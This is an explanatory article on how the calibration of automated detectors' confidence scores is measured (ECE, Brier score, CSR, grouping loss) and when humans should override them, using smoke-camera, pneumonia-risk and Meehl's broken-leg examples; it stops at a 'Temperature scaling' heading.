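# Calibration, correctness and human overrides of confident automated detectors

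## What a confidence score means and how calibration is measured

An automated detector is a computer program that examines an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a case file, and outputs a judgement about it. Most detectors also give a confidence score, which is a number or phrase that indicates how likely the judgement is to be right. Police officers, judges, doctors and managers receive these scores and can often act against them. Whether they should depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Meteorologists developed much of the theory to check weather forecasts, and researchers in medicine and machine learning now use the same tools.

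Suppose a camera system that watches buildings for smoke raises an alert marked "95%". That number can only be true of a group of alerts, because in any single case the building is either on fire or it isn't. To check it, someone has to collect all the alerts marked 95% and count the fires. The number is true if about 95 in every 100 alerts were real.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, explains the idea with rain: over the many occasions when a forecaster gives rain a probability p, it should rain on about a fraction p of them. In symbols, calibration requires that

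P(right | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that the system uses. Some systems choose among hundreds of categories and give each one a probability. For these, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, apply the condition only to the category that the system ranks highest, which is a weaker demand but a more practical one.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

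Suppose a company runs these cameras across a city and they raise 1,000 alerts. The software gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 480 of those are fires. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 260 of those are fires.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, regardless of their confidence scores. Here it is 740 out of 1,000, or 74%. This is also the base rate, the share of these alerts that were real fires.

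Calibration compares each confidence score with the share of alerts at that score that were right. The software was right on 80% of the alerts it scored 0.9 and 65% of those it scored 0.6, so it is overconfident at the top of its scale and slightly underconfident lower down.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true cases above each possible cut-off against the share of false ones. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen real fire scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, with a tie counting as half. The example has 740 × 260 = 192,400 pairs of a fire and a false alarm. The fire has 0.9 and the false alarm 0.6 in 67,200 of them, and the two scores tie in 94,000. AUROC is therefore (67,200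 + 47,000) / 192,400, or about 0.59. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, so these scores separate fires from false alarms only weakly.

A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is always right but always outputs 0.6, so its accuracy is perfect and its calibration is poor. Similarly, a model that gave every real fire a score of 0.02 and every false alarm 0.01 would rank them perfectly, but its scores for real fires would be far too low. AUROC would not detect this error, because any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, as Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE*.

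A forecaster who ignores the pictures and gives every alert a score of 0.74 is perfectly calibrated if exactly 74% of the alerts are fires, but the score can't help a fire crew decide which alert to attend first. So a vendor's claim that a detector is "well calibrated" doesn't show by itself that its scores are useful. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, accordingly distinguish between the quality of the yes-or-no decisions, the size of the probabilities and the order of the scores.

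### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

The simplest way to check calibration is to plot confidence against accuracy. An analyst sorts the outputs into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and plots one point for each, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its outputs that were right on the vertical axis. Confidence and accuracy are equal along the diagonal, so points below it show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. The plot for the smoke cameras has two points, one at (0.9, 0.8), below the diagonal, and one at (0.6, 0.65), a little above it.

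This is a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for medical researchers, recommends it as by far the most insightful way to assess calibration, preferably with a smooth curve instead of bins and with some indication of uncertainty. Showing uncertainty matters because a bin of six cases can fall far from the diagonal by chance.

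Researchers who compare dozens of models want a single number, and the usual choice is expected calibration error (ECE). For each bin, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignore its sign, and weight it by the bin's share of all outputs:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.6| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

On average, then, the stated confidence is off by 8 percentage points. Three quarters of that is overconfidence and one quarter is underconfidence, but the total doesn't show the split. Sumler and colleagues think this is a serious loss. They borrow a principle from radar tracking, where engineers treat overconfidence as much worse than underconfidence. Their example is a model that judges whether an aircraft can safely land. Underconfidence there causes some delay, but a confident mistake could kill people.

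### The Brier score and honest forecasting

The Brier score needs no bins. For each output, take the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a fire, 0 for a false alarm), square it, and average the squares. Lower is better. An alert at 0.9 costs 0.01 if there is a fire and 0.81 if there isn't. An alert at 0.6 costs 0.16 or 0.36. For the whole set:

(480 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.81 + 260 × 0.16 + 140 × 0.36) / 1,000 = 0.194

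Half of that total comes from the 120 false alarms at 0.9.

Glenn Brier, who introduced the score in 1950, squared the differences because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability increases the expected penalty.

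A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Say the true probability of fire is q and the forecaster states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The average works out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when the stated probability p equals the true chance q and positive otherwise, so stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome instead of its square, stating 0.7 would give an average of 0.42 and stating 1 would give only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

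ECE is not proper either. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine a set of cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states 0.5 every time gets an ECE close to zero, apart from sampling error. An honest forecaster states each true probability exactly, and no two of them coincide. If every distinct value forms its own group, each group holds one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least one third. Grouping nearby values into bins reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues prove that the calibration measures in use before theirs share the weakness. With those measures, replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never increases the measured error on any set of outcomes, and often reduces it. A doctor judged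 by such a measure has a reason to report something other than her real assessment of a tumour.

Some calibration measures can reward untruthful predictions. One remedy splits the confidence scale in two at a random point. In each part, it adds up the differences between prediction and outcome and squares the sum, then it averages the result over all possible split points. This measure provably rewards truthful predictions.

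### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.194 is hard to interpret by itself. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so lower is better. It is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which gives 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall 74%, or 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. Higher is better, because it means the frequency of fire differs more from one score to another. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by its complement, 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. It depends only on the cases, so no forecaster can change it. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194.

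*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the parts easier to understand by deriving them from a comparison of three forecasts of the same events. The forecast as issued scores 0.194. A recalibrated forecast, which replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.65, scores 0.187. A forecast of 0.74 for every event scores 0.1924. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration would lower the original score (0.194 − 0.187 = 0.007). Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast scores lower than the constant one (0.1924 − 0.187 = 0.0054).

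| Scores attached to the same 1,000 alerts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| Recalibrated: 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 for every fire, 0.01 for every false alarm | 0.73 | 0.711 | 1.00 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets a minimum standard for a useful forecast: its resolution should exceed its reliability term, which is equivalent to beating the constant forecast. The smoke detector fails this standard, with a resolution of 0.0054 and a reliability term of 0.007. The company would get a better Brier score by quoting 74% every time than by using the displayed confidence.

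The scores are still useful, because alerts at 0.9 are fires more often than alerts at 0.6. Relabelling them would bring the Brier score below the constant forecast's. Zhu and Ebert write in a guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix reliability afterwards but can't improve resolution. Relabelling therefore won't help if a detector's scores don't separate fires from steam. It also depends on next year's alerts resembling last year's, so it can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it now receives.

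Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores tend to be low when the event is rare, even for forecasts that involve no skill. With a base rate of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks far better than the smoke cameras' 0.194. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows this effect by simulation. Forecasts that matched every patient's true risk had a median score of 0.168 in one population and 0.054 in another. Adding 0.1 to every stated risk in the second population raised the median only to 0.064. A forecast that misstates every patient's risk can therefore score much better than a perfect forecast for a population that is harder to predict. Brier scores are comparable only on the same population, and a low score does not prove calibration.

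### Groups, bins and single cases

All of these measures describe groups. Hoessly points out that nobody can observe an individual patient's true risk, only whether the event occurred, and the same is true of a single alert. Even a perfect score therefore gives limited information to the person who has to act on it.

Suppose half of the 600 alerts at 0.9 came from kitchens, where steam resembles smoke, and half from warehouses. In the kitchens 200 of 300 were fires, and in the warehouses 280 of 300. The overall rate is still 80%, so the company could recalibrate the score to 0.8 and achieve perfect calibration overall. But a score of 0.8 would be too high for kitchens, where about 67% of alerts were fires, and too low for warehouses, where the rate was about 93%. If the software has no input that identifies the type of room, that information is missing context, and the reliability diagram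 doesn't show that it is missing.

Similar differences occur in real systems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that recognise clinical conditions and found that the calibration error was substantially higher for patients who had the condition than for patients who didn't. This held across several kinds of model and however the researchers drew the bins, but the aggregate ECE concealed it. In the smoke example, the figures so far also leave out fires that the cameras missed, because they cover only the 1,000 alerts.

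Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst groups the alerts. If all 1,000 alerts go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so ECE drops from 0.08 to 0.04 even though the detector is the same. This happens because the underconfidence at 0.6 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.9. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it.

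Narrow bins, by contrast, each hold few cases, so their accuracy varies by chance, and ECE counts this variation as miscalibration. According to the same analysis, once the bins are narrow enough to reveal a fault, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

The number of bins used to compute expected calibration error (ECE) can change which models look better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues plotted calibration error against classification error for many versions of one image classifier. The relationship reversed when they went from 15 bins, with about 2,667 images in each, to 5,000 bins, with about 8 in each. Noise from small bins inflates ECE more for less accurate models, so using too many bins makes accurate models look better calibrated by comparison. The researchers therefore advise looking at accuracy and calibration together, and they check their results against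 the Brier score.

Modest changes to the bins can also affect the measured ECE when scores cluster together. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2, a language model, for its confidence on the questions of a standard knowledge test. Most of the scores clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and the measured ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. More sophisticated estimators don't fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of squared ECE can guarantee a good answer from a finite sample without some assumption about how the true frequency varies with the score. An ECE reported without the number of bins and sample size is therefore hard to interpret.

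### A small error with a large risk

Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that ECE has a more fundamental problem than binning. It treats a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy as equally serious at every confidence level. A system that is overconfident by 5 points is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45% at a confidence of 0.55, but at 0.95 it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as the score implies.

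Expected calibration error (ECE) can provably stay tiny while the risk from confident mistakes grows without limit. Suppose 999 of 1,000 outputs are perfectly calibrated and the remaining one is wrong at a confidence of 0.999999. That mistake adds less than 0.001 to ECE, yet a calibrated system would make it only once in a million outputs at that confidence. If the confidence were even closer to 1, a calibrated system would make the mistake even more rarely, but ECE would barely change.

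Their alternative, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), divides each error by the error rate that its confidence implied:

CSR = (1/N) × the sum, over all wrong outputs, of 1 / (1 − confidence)

A calibrated system has a CSR of about 1, and a higher value suggests overconfidence. In the smoke example, each of the 120 errors at 0.9 counts for 10 and each of the 140 errors at 0.6 counts for 2.5, so CSR = (1,200 + 350) / 1,000 = 1.55. A calibrated detector would have needed 1,550 alerts to produce errors like these. Their formula for chance variation gives a standard deviation of about 0.077, so 1.55 is about seven standard deviations above 1, too far to be plausibly explained by chance.

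CSR does not measure usefulness, since the constant forecast of 0.74 has a CSR of exactly 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence that was assigned to correct outputs. For the cameras this is 0.754, barely above the plain accuracy of 0.74, and this small difference is consistent with the weak AUROC.

They tried both measures on fifteen datasets with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Without recalibration, CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation on six datasets, and by more than three standard deviations on two of them. They then applied two standard recalibration methods. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from scores to frequencies, reduced these counts from six to three and from two to zero. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase, raised them to eleven and ten.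 If every case on the top step happened to be right in the calibration sample, isotonic regression assigns that step a confidence of exactly 1, and any later errors there have an enormous effect on CSR.

About two datasets in fifteen would exceed one standard deviation by chance alone, so the three that did under Platt scaling mean little. But the ten datasets beyond three standard deviations are good evidence against judging a recalibration method by ECE alone.

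CSR has weaknesses too. It is an average, so overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in another, as can happen within a single wide bin. A few scores near 1 can also dominate it. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert its distance from 1 into a "risk probability", which measures how surprising the errors would be if the system were calibrated, not the probability that the system is overconfident. Their argument that ECE mostly reflects low-confidence outputs, because those bins are the fullest, doesn't hold for every system, because GPT-5.2's answers clustered at the top of the confidence scale. Like every measure here, CSR describes only the data used to compute it, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a shift after deployment can make a reassuring result misleading.

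### The vocabulary of overrides

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output, such as dismissing an alert from the cameras. It is corrective if the system was wrong and the person was right, and harmful if the reverse is true. Automation bias means following an automated output despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated output that is more accurate than one's own judgement.

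In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) classify decisions made with a system's help by whether the person's own judgement, the system and the final decision were each right. Their table links algorithm aversion to corrective overriding. Somebody who distrusts every alarm will dismiss some false ones, and each of those dismissals is a corrective override, so one good override is weak evidence of good judgement. They reserve the word synergy, or complementarity, for when the person and the system together are right more often than either would be alone.

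For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of the final decisions equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of corrective overrides, minus the share of harmful ones. Suppose the staff dismiss all 400 alerts at 0.6 because the confidence is low. They make 140 corrective overrides and 260 harmful ones. Suppose instead that they learn from this year's figures that 0.9 really means 0.8, and dismiss those 600 alerts for that reason. They make 120 corrective overrides and 480 harmful ones. Overconfidence has doubled the number of errors available for correction, from the 60 expected from the score to 120, but dismissing every alert is still a bad policy, especially since a missed fire does more harm than a wasted trip.

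Even in the kitchens, where the score of 0.9 is furthest from the actual share of correct alerts, ignoring every alert would be wrong twice as often as right. To do better, the staff need a way to tell which alerts are false, such as being in the kitchen and seeing a kettle boiling.

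## Missing context: the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to cut hospital costs by predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better, and the hospital would admit high-risk patients, according to a later talk by Caruana (2017), a computer scientist on the project. Some of the resulting models rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This rating matched the hospital records, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent home people who needed intensive care.

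### How the models learned the asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight statistical and machine-learning models on the records of 9,847 adults admitted to hospital with pneumonia, then tested them on 4,352 more. The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each listed 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma, and recorded whether the patient died, as about 11% did. Seven of the models could each identify a low-risk tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom at most about two died.

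One of the methods, which produced readable if-then rules, learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the other patients.

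Neither paper reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many of them died, so this explanation rests on the researchers' account. Other causes may have contributed. When Caruana and colleagues discuss similar patterns for other conditions, they suggest that those patients may also get care earlier. If asthma patients did, part of their advantage might have persisted at home.

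The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read the way they could read the rules. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, since the rule learner had. They knew several ways to fix it, such as leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

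The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. It had also learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk, but anyone could see that weight and change it. Logistic regression was somewhat worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Its AUROC was 0.77 instead of 0.86 on one dataset, and only about 0.02 lower on the other.

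Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of model, in which the effect of each finding on risk can be seen in a separate graph. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843) and found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, two patterns the original project had missed. They only suspected that early or aggressive care explained these two patterns, but finding them supports the earlier decision to distrust models that nobody could inspect.

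An expert can correct such a model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it. Deleting it makes asthma neutral, which still understates the danger. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk, and the expert can't get one from the records. Retraining the model without asthma as an input may not work either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs.

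### Why a calibration test would miss the problem

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. The records contain 1,000 of these patients, all of whom got intensive care, and 50 died. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on those records. It will also pass a test on new patients from the same hospitals, as long as doctors keep treating asthma the same way. But if a hospital uses the score to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 will die instead of 50.

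The score correctly predicts what happens to asthma patients under the usual care. To decide whether to give that care, the doctor needs to know the risk both with it and without it. The score gives only the risk with care, and no calibration measure can supply the other.

Cooper and colleagues had data only on patients admitted to hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They knew this assumption was a weak point, and it fails for the asthma patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have shown whether it held, but it would have been unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They proposed instead to give a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

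A hospital that acted on the 5% score would eventually discover its mistake, because patients with that score would start dying at a rate of 20%. Monitoring doesn't always reveal such harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. These patients now die even sooner, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's discrimination looks as good as ever.

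Good calibration after deployment doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment. In that setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it can't have changed any group's outcomes, so it was useless for the treatment decision.

### A calibrated score is an average

The hypothetical 5% would be just as misleading if half of the asthma patients had gone home, because the score would then be 12.5%, which is wrong for both halves. The smoke alerts from kitchens and warehouses had the same problem, and it can affect any calibrated score. Let s be the score, and let z stand for everything relevant that isn't among the system's inputs. By the rules of probability,

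P(event | score = s) = the sum, over all values of z, of P(event | score = s, z) × P(z | score = s)

Calibration makes the left side equal to s. A calibrated score is therefore the average true risk of the cases that receive it, weighted by how common each kind of case was in the data, and may not equal the true risk of any of them.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a group of people who all get a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do. If the subgroups are the same size, giving everyone 0.6 results in a Brier score of 0.24. A doctor who could tell the subgroups apart and gave them risks of 1 and 0.2 would score 0.08. Both sets of risks are perfectly calibrated. The difference of 0.16 is the grouping loss, which here equals the variance of the true risk among the people given 0.6.

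Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on this loss by splitting cases with the same score into subgroups and comparing how often the event happens in each. They found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, especially under distribution shift, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies a similar check to large language models. But an analyst can form subgroups only from recorded data. If nobody recorded whether a kettle was boiling, the check can't separate the alerts that occurred with a boiling kettle from the rest.

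There is also no single correct group to average over. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) consider Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. The estimate starts from the figure for white men aged 75, rises because of a damaged heart valve, falls because he walks five miles a day, and rises again because of another heart condition. Each figure is a correct frequency for people who share the facts used so far. Adding facts makes the group more like Meehl but also smaller, and ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups.

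### Why the context is missing

Often nobody recorded the relevant fact. Cooper and colleagues note that a doctor considering home treatment would also have to ask whether family members could help, which wasn't among the 46 findings. Their database also used the same code, zero, for a normal test result and a missing one. When Caruana and colleagues examined heart rate, 91% of the patients had a zero. In such cases the score is a reasonable starting point, which a doctor can adjust for what she finds at the bedside, such as the patient's pulse.

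The records showed which patients had asthma, but intensive care had changed their outcomes. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the asthma patients in them would also have gone to intensive care. A doctor can't correct the score by adjusting for asthma as if it were new information, because the model has already used it. She has to replace the score with an estimate of the patient's risk at home. Cooper and colleagues planned to study a second dataset that included people treated at home. That would be better, but doctors tend to send home the patients who look healthiest, which can also distort the comparison.

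The training data may also lack cases like the one being scored. Cooper and colleagues excluded children and patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. A model would still produce a score for such a patient if someone entered the findings, but the score wouldn't reflect an observed frequency among similar patients, so the averaging argument doesn't apply. The asthma case is partly an example of this, since the database included nobody who had stayed at home.

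### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of an unrecorded fact comes from a 1954 book by Meehl. A sociologist's formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick with the formula. Psychologists now call any rare but decisive fact like this a broken-leg case.

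Meehl didn't think such cases justified overriding formulas in general. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies that compared expert judgement with a formula or other mechanical procedure, on tasks such as medical diagnosis and predicting parole violations. The mechanical procedure was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the remaining 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

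Grove and Meehl infer from this that experts' overrides tend to be wrong. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and they aren't. Strictly, this follows only for the studies where the formula was more accurate. In the tied studies, the overrides must have been right about as often as wrong, even though the experts had extra information.

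Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in the argument. Experts sometimes disagree with a formula because they have spotted something special about a case, but often they weigh the same facts differently, and inconsistently from one case to the next. Good broken-leg overrides could exist and still be hidden by these other disagreements, and stopping the good overrides might make the experts less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

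They advise overriding rarely, and they explain why the broken leg is a misleading model for other decisions. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows that its wearer won't go to the cinema. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has changed is less sure of both the fact and what follows from it. People also remember the times they could have corrected the formula and forget the times they would have spoiled a good prediction. Similarly, some judges who set bail seem to misuse what they see in court.

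### How strong the evidence for an override must be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this advice more precise. It is easiest to use with odds. A score of 0.95 means that the system is right 95 times for every 5 times it is wrong, so the odds are 19 to 1. When a person learns a new fact,

odds that the system is right = odds from the score × P(fact | system right) / P(fact | system wrong)

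The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Both of its probabilities are for cases with the same score, so a fact the system has already used counts only for the information it adds beyond that score.

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the person should override the system once the odds that it is right fall below 1. Lowering those odds from 19 to below 1 takes a fact that is more than 19 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right.

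The hip cast easily passes this kind of test. A probability of 0.84 gives odds of 5.25. Suppose one in 1,000 people who stay at home despite the formula's prediction is in a hip cast, compared with one in a million of those who go out. A hip cast is then 1,000 times more likely if the formula is wrong, which lowers the odds to about 0.005. Only this ratio affects the odds, so it doesn't matter that hip casts are rare in both groups.

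A boiling kettle is weaker evidence. Suppose a smoke camera raises an alert with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, and there is a boiling kettle nearby in 60% of false alarms and 2% of real fires. A kettle is then 30 times as common in false alarms, so seeing one lowers the odds of a real fire from 19 to 0.63, or a 39% chance. If dismissing a real fire and acting on a false alarm are equally bad, the staff should dismiss the alert.

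Of course, almost nobody would ignore a 39% chance of fire, because the mistakes are not equally bad. Let A be the cost of following the system when it is wrong, and B the cost of overriding it when it is right. If p is the probability that it is right, following costs (1 − p) × A on average and overriding costs p × B. Overriding is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) < A / B

which is the same as saying that p is below A / (A + B). If ignoring a real fire is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, the odds have to fall below 0.1. The fact would then have to be 190 times likelier in a false alarm, and the kettle isn't nearly enough.

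In medicine, wrongly trusting a model can do more harm than wrongly overriding it. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 95% chance of surviving at home, or odds of 19 to 1, and the hospital considers a death at home nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The hospital should admit the patient if the odds of survival fall below 9 to 1. Even a modest warning sign can lower the odds that far, because it only has to be just over twice as likely in patients who would die at home as in those who would survive.

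The pneumonia researchers built such costs into some of their models. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) point out that the model with the fewest errors overall may not have the right balance between the two kinds of error. Cooper and colleagues varied the cost ratio in their rule learner from 1 to 80. At 80, the formula above implies that a hospital should admit anyone whose risk of death exceeds 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

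The cutoff also affects how much harm the asthma error could have done. The hypothetical asthma patients with a score of 5% would still have stayed in hospital with a cutoff of 1.2%, but would have gone home with a cutoff of 10%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9.

### Unreliable readings and unreliable scores

So far the staff have known for certain whether there was a kettle. Suppose instead that they check a blurry picture and report a boiling kettle in 90% of cases where there is one and 5% of cases where there isn't. They will now report one in 56% of false alarms (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) and 6.7% of real fires (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98). The ratio drops from 30 to about 8.4 because they sometimes report a kettle that isn't there. The odds of a real fire are then 2.3 to 1, or about 69%, and the staff should follow the alert even if both mistakes are equally bad.

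However decisive a fact is, a person's report of it is limited as evidence by how accurately they observe it. Even if the fact were present in every false alarm and in no real fire, the ratio for the report would be the rate of correct sightings divided by the rate of imagined ones. For that ratio to exceed 19, a person who never misses the fact must imagine it in less than about 5.3% of the cases where it is absent. This is why it matters that a hip cast is hard to mistake. An interviewer's impression of someone's character from a short interview may be relevant to what that person will do, but few interviewers could show that they are wrong so rarely.

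The calculation also depends on the score being calibrated. If alerts marked 0.95 are really fires only 80% of the time, the starting odds of a fire are 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The blurry kettle then reduces the chance of a fire to about 32%, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the staff should dismiss the alert after all. People who rely on an overconfident score will demand too much evidence before they override it, and those who rely on an underconfident one will demand too little and make harmful overrides.

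The score also has to be calibrated for the decision at hand. The hypothetical asthma patients have a 95% chance of survival in intensive care, or odds of 19 to 1, but only an 80% chance at home, or 4 to 1. A hospital that requires odds of at least 9 to 1 to send someone home would admit them based on the second figure. A doctor who knows why asthma patients survive can see that the calculation used the wrong survival probability, so she doesn't need a "broken leg", an unusual fact about the particular patient.

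For a patient unlike anyone in the training data, there may be no correct starting number. The formula still gives an answer if someone enters 19, but that answer means little unless the system has been right 19 times out of 20 on cases of that kind.

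## Image classifiers on unfamiliar data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds or stages of an eye disease. Researchers test whether scores calibrated on familiar data stay calibrated under distribution shift by blurring pictures, adding artificial fog or collecting new pictures from another hospital. Often the scores don't stay calibrated, and the usual corrections can make calibration worse.

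### How a network produces a probability

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. The last layer produces one raw number, or logit, for each category. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so the program turns them into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

probability of category k = exp(logit k) / the sum of exp(logit) over all categories

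Suppose a smoke camera sorts images into three categories, and one image gets logits of 5 for fire, 2 for steam and 1 for neither. The exponentials of these logits are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The probability of fire is therefore 148.4 / 158.5, or 94%. The highest probability usually serves as the confidence score.

The softmax formula doesn't measure whether an image resembles the training images. It only compares the categories with one another, so adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. If a swarm of insects covers the lens, the three probabilities still add up to 100%, and one of them can be close to 100% if its logit is only a few points higher than the others.

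*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one common family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as inputs become more extreme. These networks use an operation, ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. When every number in the input is multiplied by the same growing factor, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate. The rates almost always differ between categories, so one category's logit pulls steadily ahead of the others. If there are two categories and the gap between their logits equals the factor, the confidence is 73% at a factor of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10.

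Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and their values can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every strange photograph gets a high confidence score, but it does show that the usual design has no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs become less familiar.

### Temperature scaling

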